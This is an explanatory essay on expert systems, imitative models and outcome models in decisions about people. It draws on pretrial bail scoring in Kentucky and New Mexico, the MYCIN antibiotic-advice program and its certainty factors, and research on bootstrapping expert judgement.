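# Expert systems and imitative algorithms in decisions about people: what they can do and where human judgement must remain

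## What decision-support tools are and which part of a decision they take over

A decision-support tool is software that gives advice, a score or a recommendation to a person making a decision. Doctors, judges, benefit officers and admissions staff use such tools when they decide about other people. Some tools apply rules that experts wrote down, some copy what experts decided in past cases, and some predict what will happen next. They also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the person using them. That person may weigh a score alongside other evidence, or the score may settle the case before anyone reviews it.

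### The parts of one decision

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on drug, traffic and gun charges. A district judge had to decide whether he would wait for his trial at home or in jail. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). Judges often make this choice in minutes, but it has several parts, and software can handle some of them much more easily than others.

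Before any tool runs, somebody has to frame the question and list the options. In American bail law, where liberty before trial is the norm, the question is roughly which conditions will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Legislatures and courts draw up the list of options. Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* lists a signature, a third party's guarantee, cash and property, and the same office texts defendants to remind them of their court dates.

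The next step in a decision is gathering the facts. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and past court attendance. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to take these facts only from official records and ignore anything the defendant tells them. Most, but not all, of this is clerical work that a program could do. For example, if one record gives the defendant's age as 21 and another gives it as 31, the scorer has to notice that his adult arrests go back ten years and use 31.

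Arnold Ventures built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to handle the prediction part of a decision. The tool estimates a defendant's chances of missing court, of a new arrest, and of a new arrest for violence. It does this by adding points. The score for missing court adds one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, and one for a missed hearing more than two years ago. It also adds two points for one missed hearing in the past two years, or four for more than one.

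A prediction alone does not determine what to do. Someone has to weigh the harm of jailing a person who would have come back, and who may lose his job, against the harm to the court and perhaps a victim if a released person disappears. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, makes the general point that many different recommendations are compatible with the same prediction, because going from a prediction to a recommendation requires a value judgement. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA recommends neither release nor detention and leaves each jurisdiction to write its own table for turning scores into conditions.

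Software can apply such a table, but people write it and can write it badly. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) describes a New Mexico table whose highest-risk cells carried a label suggesting detention. Nobody had meant the tool to recommend detention, so in April 2023 the courts replaced the label with the name of the strictest supervision level. The supervision itself stayed the same. Nearly 18% of the study's 22,387 cases had fallen into those cells.

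A person then makes the decision. A judge usually has more information than the score, including the police report, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's work and housing, and both lawyers' arguments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the recommendations that a local formula derived from the PSA. The two differed in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and in about a quarter when the judge had seen it.

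Last, somebody answers for the choice by giving reasons, facing an appeal, and taking the blame if the released man hurts someone. A program can print the nine facts and the points, but it cannot bear the consequences of a wrong decision.

### What goes into a score

Each fact that earns points is a *cue*, the term for any recorded fact about a case that a person or a model uses. A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing last year gets four points in total toward the missed-hearings score, which the PSA converts to a 4 out of 6. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked such scores against what happened in 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico court districts.

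| Points | Score | Share who appeared in court |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 83.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 63.3% |
| 5 or 6 | 5 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 6 | 48.5% |

The *label* is the recorded answer that builders fit a model to reproduce. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), for example, counts a missed pretrial hearing as a "failure to appear" only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Two people who miss the same kind of hearing can therefore get different labels if one judge issues a warrant and the other takes no action.

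A *threshold* is the score at which a tool recommends an action or raises a warning. The PSA's warning flag for violence appears at four points out of a possible seven. A judge who sees only the flag cannot tell a defendant with three points from one with none.

The *base rate* is how common an event is among the people whom the tool scores. In the New Mexico cases, 6% of defendants had a new violent charge. The figure was 12.7% among those with the violence flag, nearly three times the 4.7% among the rest, but about seven in eight flagged defendants still had no new violent charge. When an event is rare, most warnings of it will be false alarms unless the tool separates people far better than this one does. Base rates also vary from place to place. In one of the two districts, 65% of defendants appeared in court, compared with 79% in the other.

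### Three kinds of tool

An *expert system* is a program that applies explicit if-then rules, taken from human experts, to the facts of a case. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by the builders of a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, divides such a system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which chains them to reach a conclusion. A rule from an experienced bail officer might be "If the defendant has missed two hearings and has no fixed address, then recommend weekly check-ins."

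An *imitative algorithm* is a model fitted to reproduce what people decided, judged or wrote. The name is descriptive, not a standard technical term. For example, a court could fit a model to ten years of its own bail decisions and use it to predict what bail its judges would set for each new defendant. Such a model scores well whenever it matches the judges, even where they were wrong.

An *outcome model* is fitted to what later happened, regardless of what any expert thought at the time. The PSA is an example. Its builders applied regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each fact adds to the chance of an outcome, to about 750,000 past cases. They then turned the resulting weights into the PSA's whole-number points.

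The printed form of a tool does not show which kind it is. Kentucky's older bail scale gave seven points for a new offence while another case was pending and two for lack of a settled local address. The sheet would look the same whether an official had guessed those numbers or a statistician had estimated them, so one has to ask where they came from. Working systems also mix the kinds. In Dane County, an outcome model produces the scores, and then a formula that people wrote turns them into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The formula allows for local resources and tolerance of risk.

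Today's language models are mixtures too. Developers first train them to imitate by having them predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Developers then train the models on people's ratings of their answers, so the standard is still human judgement, but it is now what people approve of rather than what they wrote. They also train the models on tasks with checkable results, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass its tests, where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When a doctor asks such a model for a diagnosis, all of this training affects the answer, but it is hard to establish how much each kind contributes.

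### Advising, recommending by default and deciding automatically

The same score can leave a judge almost free or can replace the judge altogether. Kentucky has tried the whole range on one decision.

Until June 2011, the state's judges received a rating of each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, but only as advice that they were free to ignore. In the last months of this arrangement, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, and judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those.

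The legislature then passed a law making no money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could still depart from it. Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk line, who got the new recommendation, with those just above it, who did not. Because Kentucky calculated the scores as before, this comparison separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line. This is probably because a judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation takes only part of the blame if things go wrong.

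A default is still much weaker than an order. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the default in about two-thirds of cases.

Since January 2017, some defendants in Kentucky have been released without a judge making the decision. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes how staff must check each arrested person's risk score and charge against fixed criteria and release those who qualify. The criteria cover low- to moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours or some lesser felonies. A member of staff still enters the data and sends the paperwork to the jail, but has little discretion. In practice the rule determines the outcome, however data protection law might classify the staff member's involvement.

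Two features of this arrangement matter for automation generally. First, the judges of Kentucky's Supreme Court did the weighing themselves, once for everybody, when they authorised the protocol. Second, the rule can only release people. Anyone who fails the criteria goes to a judge, whom staff must call within 24 hours of booking.

### A short history

Statistical prediction about individuals is roughly a century old. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a method for predicting success on parole, which Illinois used for decades, and in the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl made comparing such methods with expert judgement a subject of research. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the early tools to the belief that an inborn inferior class commits most crime. On that view, a parole board had to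 separate prisoners who could reform from those the state should confine for as long as the law allowed. Stevenson and Cox do not think this origin condemns present-day tools. It does show how much a tool's use depends on the question the board is trying to answer, since the same calculations could have helped it decide who needed a job and a place to live.

Expert systems followed in the 1970s. The early ones were large American research programs that took years to build, and according to Shadbolt's *Expert systems* (1989), four out of six prominent examples never got past the prototype stage. The technology spread after researchers removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the reasoning program as an empty "shell", which other people could fill with their own rules. It succeeded at more modest work than replacing a consultant physician. By 1987 a typical commercial system in Britain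 had fewer than 100 rules, ran on a personal computer and diagnosed faults in a piece of equipment.

Builders later turned increasingly to machine learning, fitting models to large sets of records instead of interviewing experts. The resulting tools vary widely in complexity. A clerk can work out a PSA score on paper, whereas Albright describes COMPAS, another tool used in American criminal courts, as a black box with hundreds of inputs. Language models, in wide use since the early 2020s, do not need a fixed list of cues, so a user can give them a police report or medical notes unedited.

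### Two reasons for keeping a person

A court might keep a judge because the tool is worse at the task. The PSA uses nine facts, while the judge has many more, some of them decisive. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the Dane County judge with the PSA-based recommendation, or with a language model, would have sorted defendants less accurately. But they tested a language model available in 2024, and a later one might reverse the result, so any argument for a human decision-maker that rests on accuracy has to be tested again as the tools change.

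Other arguments do not depend on accuracy. If the New Mexico courts had detained everyone with a violence flag, they would have jailed about eight people for each one who went on to face a new violent charge. A better model might reduce that number to four or two, but it would not settle how many people a state may jail to prevent one such charge, or whether the state owes a defendant not yet convicted a hearing before someone who must explain the decision.

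## Writing an expert's knowledge down as rules

An expert system is the easiest kind of tool to inspect, because a person wrote every rule and another person can read them. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built to help doctors choose antibiotics. Its builders published their methods, some of their internal arguments and several of their failures. Someone writing rules for a benefits office or a court would go through the same steps they did.

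### Choosing a task and questioning the experts

Builders first need a task small enough to finish. MYCIN's builders started with bacterial infections of the blood and later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat both before the laboratory has identified the organism. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the builders' 1984 book, lists what makes a task suitable. The possible answers come from a fixed list, which for MYCIN held 120 organisms. The program judges the patient's condition at one point in time and does not follow the case for days. Experts need some time to reach an answer, but not dozens of hours. It also helped that a case could have several acceptable answers.

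A "knowledge engineer" usually gets the knowledge out of the experts, by learning enough of the subject to question them and turn their answers into rules. The MYCIN team tried to let doctors enter rules without this help and largely failed. Doctors found it easier to criticise the program's handling of a particular patient than to state general rules, and their first attempts at rules were often too broad. When experts thought in different concepts, the team had no method for reaching agreement. It put one person, called the "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. A doctor using the program would see the chosen rule, with no sign that another specialist might have written it differently.

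The team also had to fix a vocabulary. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, counts 65 kinds of fact that the program could handle, each with its permitted values. Fever was yes or no, and the identity of an organism had to come from the list. Some terms were still vague. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, one question required the doctor to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The rules worked as intended only if the doctor and whoever wrote the rule meant the same thing by that word. Legal terms such as "good cause" raise the same problem.

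Then came the rules themselves. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print one called RULE037. In plainer words, it runs:

- If the organism is Gram-negative, meaning that it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain,
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it can grow with or without oxygen,
- and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is one of the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

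Shortliffe's version of RULE037 has no condition about the hospital, so the team evidently revised the rule. By 1973 they had run about a hundred cases of blood infection through the program and corrected the rules whenever the advice looked wrong. The collection grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978.

### From a goal to a question

MYCIN used *backward chaining*, starting from the conclusion it was trying to reach and working back to the facts it needed. The University of Texas's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarises the method in a few lines. If a fact is already on record, the program uses it. Otherwise, if a rule could establish the fact, the program checks each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule could establish it, the program asks the user. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow.

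Scott and colleagues follow one consultation in which the goal is to identify an organism. RULE003 can help, but only once the organism's family is known. RULE037 can establish the family, and the program already has the first three facts that this rule requires. The rule also depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can determine that, so the program asks the doctor in question 15.

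The doctor can type WHY instead of answering. The program prints RULE037, separating the three conditions it has established from the one it has yet to establish. If the doctor types WHY again, the program goes one step up the chain and prints RULE003, which uses the organism's family to find its identity. The doctor can type HOW to go down the chain. When the doctor asks how the program knows that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites RULE027. When the doctor asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

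The program looks up these answers in a record of the goals it has pursued and the rules it has tried. The answers are accurate, since the rules on the screen are the ones that led to the question or conclusion. But the doctor cannot tell from them whether a rule is any good.

### The reasons that the rules leave out

William Clancey, a member of the team, ran into this limit when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule might accept stained teeth if no other drug would save the child, but a program that has only the rule cannot weigh the drug's harm against the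 alternatives.

Some conditions have nothing to do with medicine. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism. Its author assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to spare the doctor a pointless question. In the program, the age check looks exactly like a medical condition, so a later editor could not tell what removing it would do. Clancey reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify.

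Longer interviews would have recovered only some of the missing reasons. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. An expert can therefore give the builders a good rule without being able to tell them when to break it. This is a serious gap in a tool for deciding about people, because those with unusual cases are often the ones who most need a human to depart from the rule.

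### Adding up uncertain evidence

The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules rarely spoke in certainties. They said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The builders therefore gave nearly every rule a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, the program combines them as

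x + y(1 − x)

Two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between belief and certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. If the 0.76 then feeds into another rule with a strength of 0.8, the program multiplies the two and gets about 0.61.

The formula goes wrong when both rules rest on the same observation. Suppose one rule gives 0.6 for a high temperature and another gives 0.4 for a fever, and a nurse has taken the patient's temperature once. That single reading might justify a belief of 0.6, but the program still reports 0.76.

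Heckerman shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that the error arises because the formula is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. His example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If each report alone justified a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula would give 0.875 for all three. It would still give 0.875 if the reports all came from one source, although a listener who discovered this would go back to about 0.5.

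MYCIN's builders knew about this problem and kept overlapping rules on purpose, so the program could still reach a conclusion when some test results were missing. When all the results were available, the program had no safeguard against counting the same information twice. The builders put related evidence into a single rule where they could, and relied on the doctors who wrote and reviewed the rules to notice the remaining overlaps.

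MYCIN's certainty factors also contained value judgements. For patients with burns, a rule gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, partly because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A high certainty factor could therefore mean that an infection was likely, or that it would be dangerous to miss. MYCIN combined the expert's estimate of the risk and view of how much risk to accept in one number, whereas a judge who uses a bail score can at least see the prediction separately from the table that turns it into a recommendation.

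The exact values of the certainty factors mattered little for MYCIN's task. In 1979 Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, rounded them to coarser scales and ran ten meningitis cases again. Even when they allowed only the values -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment changed in three cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. Because one antibiotic works against many organisms, a doctor can choose the right drug from a partly wrong list. The team accepted that the method would be less trustworthy for a task that required a single best diagnosis.

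### The meningitis test

The team had already evaluated MYCIN twice on blood infections, and experts had approved about 75% of its advice each time. *The Problem of Evaluation*, also from the 1984 book, explains why these results were hard to interpret. The experts knew they were assessing a computer and may have been stricter than with a colleague. Nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received, either.

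Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers compared ten prescribers on each case: MYCIN, five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident, a medical student, and the doctors who had treated the patient. All except the treating doctors worked from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

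| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patient | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, and all the ratings concerned the same ten patients. That is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as the specialists on these cases, but not that it prescribed better. Yu and colleagues chose varied and difficult cases, so the percentages would probably have been different for a typical group of patients.

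Using experts as the standard was also difficult because they disagreed with one another. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the program's choice as unacceptable, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight. A low rating might mean that the treatment was bad, or only that the evaluator belonged to a different school of practice.

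The only check that did not depend on opinion was whether the treatment would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN and the patients' own doctors both passed this check in all ten cases, but the doctors gave two or three drugs to eight patients, and for six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. No patient received treatment on MYCIN's advice, so the study could not show whether using the program would have saved lives or prevented side effects.

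### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

The team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infection rules in 1978. The reasons were practical, not poor advice. For each consultation, doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which were already answered on other computers in the same building. They could not enter the fact they thought most important until the program prompted them for it. The program needed expensive research computers and covered only a few kinds of infection. Most doctors would rather have phoned a specialist. The builders later admitted they had been naive to think doctors would adopt a program because it did a needed job well.

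In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) reports asking specialists whether a company should sell MYCIN to doctors with their own microcomputers. Some would have agreed if someone kept the program up to date. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program responded to the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response". Other specialists thought MYCIN was nowhere near ready for anything but experiments, because it did not detect when it had reached its limits.

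### How rule systems fail

McCarthy illustrates those specialists' point with the example of a cholera patient. If a doctor told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then from severe diarrhoea, which needs its own treatment. MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death. McCarthy once told the program that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and it accepted the answer.

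McCarthy thought MYCIN could still work reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. A physician would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. This argument for keeping a person involved rests on accuracy, and it has weakened because today's language models can readily explain that a cholera patient needs fluids urgently. But even a recent system has MYCIN's problem if it is made only of written rules, because it contains only what its authors thought to include.

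Rules that are each sensible can also give absurd results together. Heckerman describes a man called Holmes whose neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Under one rule, an alarm is strong evidence of a burglary, and after the two calls the program's certainty of a burglary is 0.94. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. An earthquake can also set off the alarm, so the news should make a burglary less likely. Instead, it increases the program's certainty that the alarm is ringing, and the rule about alarms then raises the certainty of a burglary to 0.99.

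Holmes could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, but it would lower his belief in a burglary even when nobody had heard an alarm. To get every case right with rules like this, he would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news reports.

Clancey had found the same problem inside the MYCIN project. In a 1976 memo to colleagues, he wrote three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain counted slightly in favour of rain (0.1), as did a cloudy sky (0.1), and summer counted heavily against it (−0.9). On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, Clancey would have put his belief in rain at 0.5, since both signs are unusual in summer, but the formula the team used at the time gave −0.71.

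Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits made this a general criticism of medical rule systems in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987). They argued that the author of a rule has to foresee how it will interact with every other rule, and that new knowledge often interferes with old knowledge in ways that are hard to repair. Even 500 rules form almost 125,000 pairs, not counting larger groups. They also noted that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in limited tasks such as finding faults on telephone lines, where mistakes are easier to tolerate than in diagnosing a seriously ill patient.

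Even successful expert systems needed constant work. XCON, originally called R1, checked orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts fitted together. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that XCON grew from about 750 rules in its first prototype in 1980 to about 3,500, and that the company put more than 50 person-years into its development. Nearly half of the added rules refined existing functions, and most of the others covered new computers. The company almost cancelled the project three times, because managers had expected it to perform like an expert immediately and the prototype kept making mistakes. By 1986 XCON was handling over 97% of orders for one family of machines. It was still expensive to maintain, but the savings easily justified the expense. A hospital or benefits office that adopts a rule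 system takes on the same continuing expense, and if it stops paying for updates, the system will keep applying outdated rules.

### Written rules today and drafting by language models

Hand-written rules remain common where the knowledge is already explicit and somebody has a duty to maintain it. Hospital software compares each newly prescribed drug with the patient's other medicines and warns the doctor if a pair is on a list of dangerous combinations, though doctors dismiss many of these warnings. Tax programs and benefit calculators apply thresholds and formulas from legislation. These systems rarely have to combine weak evidence, so they avoid most of the trouble with certainty factors.

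Another advantage of tax and benefit rules is that they are correct if they match the law, as with a rule that reduces a benefit by a set amount for each pound earned. A medical rule tries to describe how disease works, and it can be wrong however carefully its author writes it. A tax or benefit program can still misstate the law, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it calculated welfare debts from averaged income.

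Language models make rules faster to draft. MYCIN's builders considered having a program extract rules from journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles for the software of the time would take as much thought as writing the rules by hand. A current language model can read a regulation without such preparation and draft if-then rules, a list of the facts they require and a set of test cases. It can also write a reason beside each rule, which would have helped Clancey's students, although a plausible reason may not be the legislators' own.

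This mainly speeds up the stages in which the knowledge is already on paper. A draft can run without errors and still omit an exception from a later chapter of the regulation, and test cases from the same model may repeat the omission. An official therefore needs to work out the correct answers to some cases independently and compare them with the program's. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, and may in time find more of them than the official does. But even these models cannot remove the choice that arises when a regulation does not cover a case or two of its provisions conflict. If the model supplies its own rule and the agency adopts the draft without noticing, the agency has made a policy that nobody with the authority to make it has considered.

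## Training a model to copy the expert or to predict the outcome

Experts often cannot explain the rules they follow, as Clancey found, but they leave a record of their decisions. Developers can train a model to predict those decisions or to predict what happened afterwards. This choice determines what counts as a mistake. Training a model to match a doctor's diagnoses penalises it for detecting a disease that the doctor missed.

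### Replacing an expert with an equation

The simplest way to copy an expert is *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. Suppose an admissions tutor has rated 200 applicants from 1 to 5. The model's builder records each applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and strength of reference letters, then uses linear regression to find the weights on these cues that best reproduce the tutor's ratings. The college then puts each new applicant's cues into the equation and uses the result in place of the tutor's rating. Nobody checks whether the applicants the tutor rated highly went on to do well.

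The idea of copying an expert with a model is about a century old. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested using linear models to work out what was on a corn judge's mind. The equation only has to give answers similar to the judge's, even if it does not describe how the judge thinks.

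Surprisingly, the copy is often better than the original. A tutor may give a file a 4 in the morning but would have given it a 3 after a run of strong applicants. The regression averages over these inconsistencies, and the equation then gives identical files identical ratings. But the tutor may notice something important that none of the three cues records, and the equation loses that. Copying helps when the gain from consistency is larger than the loss from leaving out such information.

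### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a formula for this trade-off. It comes from the "lens model" of Egon Brunswik, who pictured the cues as a lens through which a person views something that cannot be observed directly, such as an applicant's future performance. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give it as

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Rs²)·√(1−Re²)

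Each letter is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Two equations use the same cues. One, the copy, is fitted to the expert's judgements, and the other is fitted to the outcomes.

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the equation fitted to them.
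- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the copy.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if the expert weights the cues roughly as the outcomes warrant.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to depart from the usual pattern in the right direction, for example because of a telling fact that is not among the cues.

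The copy follows its own equation perfectly, so its Rs is 1. The second term of the formula is then zero, and the copy's accuracy is G·Re.

For an expert with a G of 0.9 and an Rs of 0.7, on a task where Re is 0.6, the copy's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The expert's own accuracy is the sum of two terms. The first is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38, and the second is C × 0.71 × 0.8. The expert's accuracy is therefore about 0.44 if C is 0.1 and about 0.61 if C is 0.4. The expert is more accurate than the copy only if C is above about 0.28.

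A builder cannot tell which situation applies from the expert's judgements alone. The judgements can be used to estimate Rs, but estimating G, Re and C requires outcomes. A builder who copies an expert because no outcome data exist therefore assumes, without being able to check, that the expert's departures from habit are mostly noise.

### How much copying has gained

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 task settings from 78 papers. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and their copies' averaged 0.64. Copying helped more when the outcome was predictable, when the judges were inexperienced, and when they were given the cues, as an admissions tutor is with a sheet of scores, instead of having to find them, as a radiologist does in a scan. C averaged 0.17 in settings with experts and 0.03 in those with novices, which suggests that experts know useful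 things that a linear equation leaves out.

Kaufmann and Wittmann later analysed a smaller set of tasks chosen to resemble real decisions, excluding studies that gave judges feedback on their accuracy. The copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, but the average gain was only 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, with a margin of error for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. Kaufmann and Wittmann do not consider the difference between experts and novices clearly established. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

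Both reviews calculated the copies' accuracy from G and Re instead of testing the copies on fresh cases, which probably overstates it a little. The uncorrected figures support the claim that a copy meant to stand in for experienced professionals will be about as accurate as they are, more consistent and much cheaper, but they are weak evidence that it will be more accurate.

### Random weights do about as well

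Early researchers said these copies succeeded because the equation separates an expert's policy from erratic behaviour. If that is right, the expert's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Corrigan tested this by drawing the weights at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour, and put all the cues on a common scale. For each of five tasks, they built 10,000 such models and one that gave every cue the same weight.

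The figures are average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students predicting other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Admissions committee predicting later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
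| Volunteers estimating the value of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The copies beat the judges in all five tasks. But random weights beat the copies in three of the five, and equal weights beat them in all five. The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students, so that row is less reliable than the others. Even so, the copies probably didn't owe their success to the experts' sense of how much each cue matters, because random weights did about as well.

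The reason is that a linear score is not very sensitive to its weights as long as the signs are right. If two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. This suggests why rounding regression weights to whole-number points, as the builders of the Public Safety Assessment did, need not reduce accuracy much.

The experts did contribute by choosing the cues and judging which way each one should affect the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded several features of each sample, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. A model trained to copy the severity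 ratings would have been learning to reproduce the part of the doctors' work that was of no use for predicting survival.

How a copy is built also affects how well it performs. In another study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their copies about 72%, so bootstrapping seemed, unusually, to have failed. Another researcher, Goldberg, noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the copies again. After that, 72% of the copies were more accurate than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their copies.

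So a college that has sensible cues but no outcome data probably gains little by fitting an equation to its tutors' judgements. It could instead put the cues on a common scale and add them up, which would also make it obvious that the college chose the weights.

### What a copy takes from its teachers

Current models can copy patterns much more complex than a weighted sum, and courts and hospitals now have far more decisions on file. Anyone building a model from many experts' decisions must choose whose to copy.

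In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) modelled the decisions of 21 magistrates in 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or demanded money. For each magistrate, the researchers fitted a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge. Trees with at most five levels of questions reproduced at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

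That figure is high partly because the researchers had first removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18% of the total. Before this step, the best tree for each magistrate matched anywhere from about 60% to 99% of decisions. The researchers read the files of 100 removed cases and traced every one to a form error, charges in another county or details that came out at the hearing. One defendant, for example, had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Manchanda and colleagues treat such cases as noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe a magistrate's general habits. But the custody was the reason for the decision in this defendant's case, and a copy trained on the court's database would have left it out.

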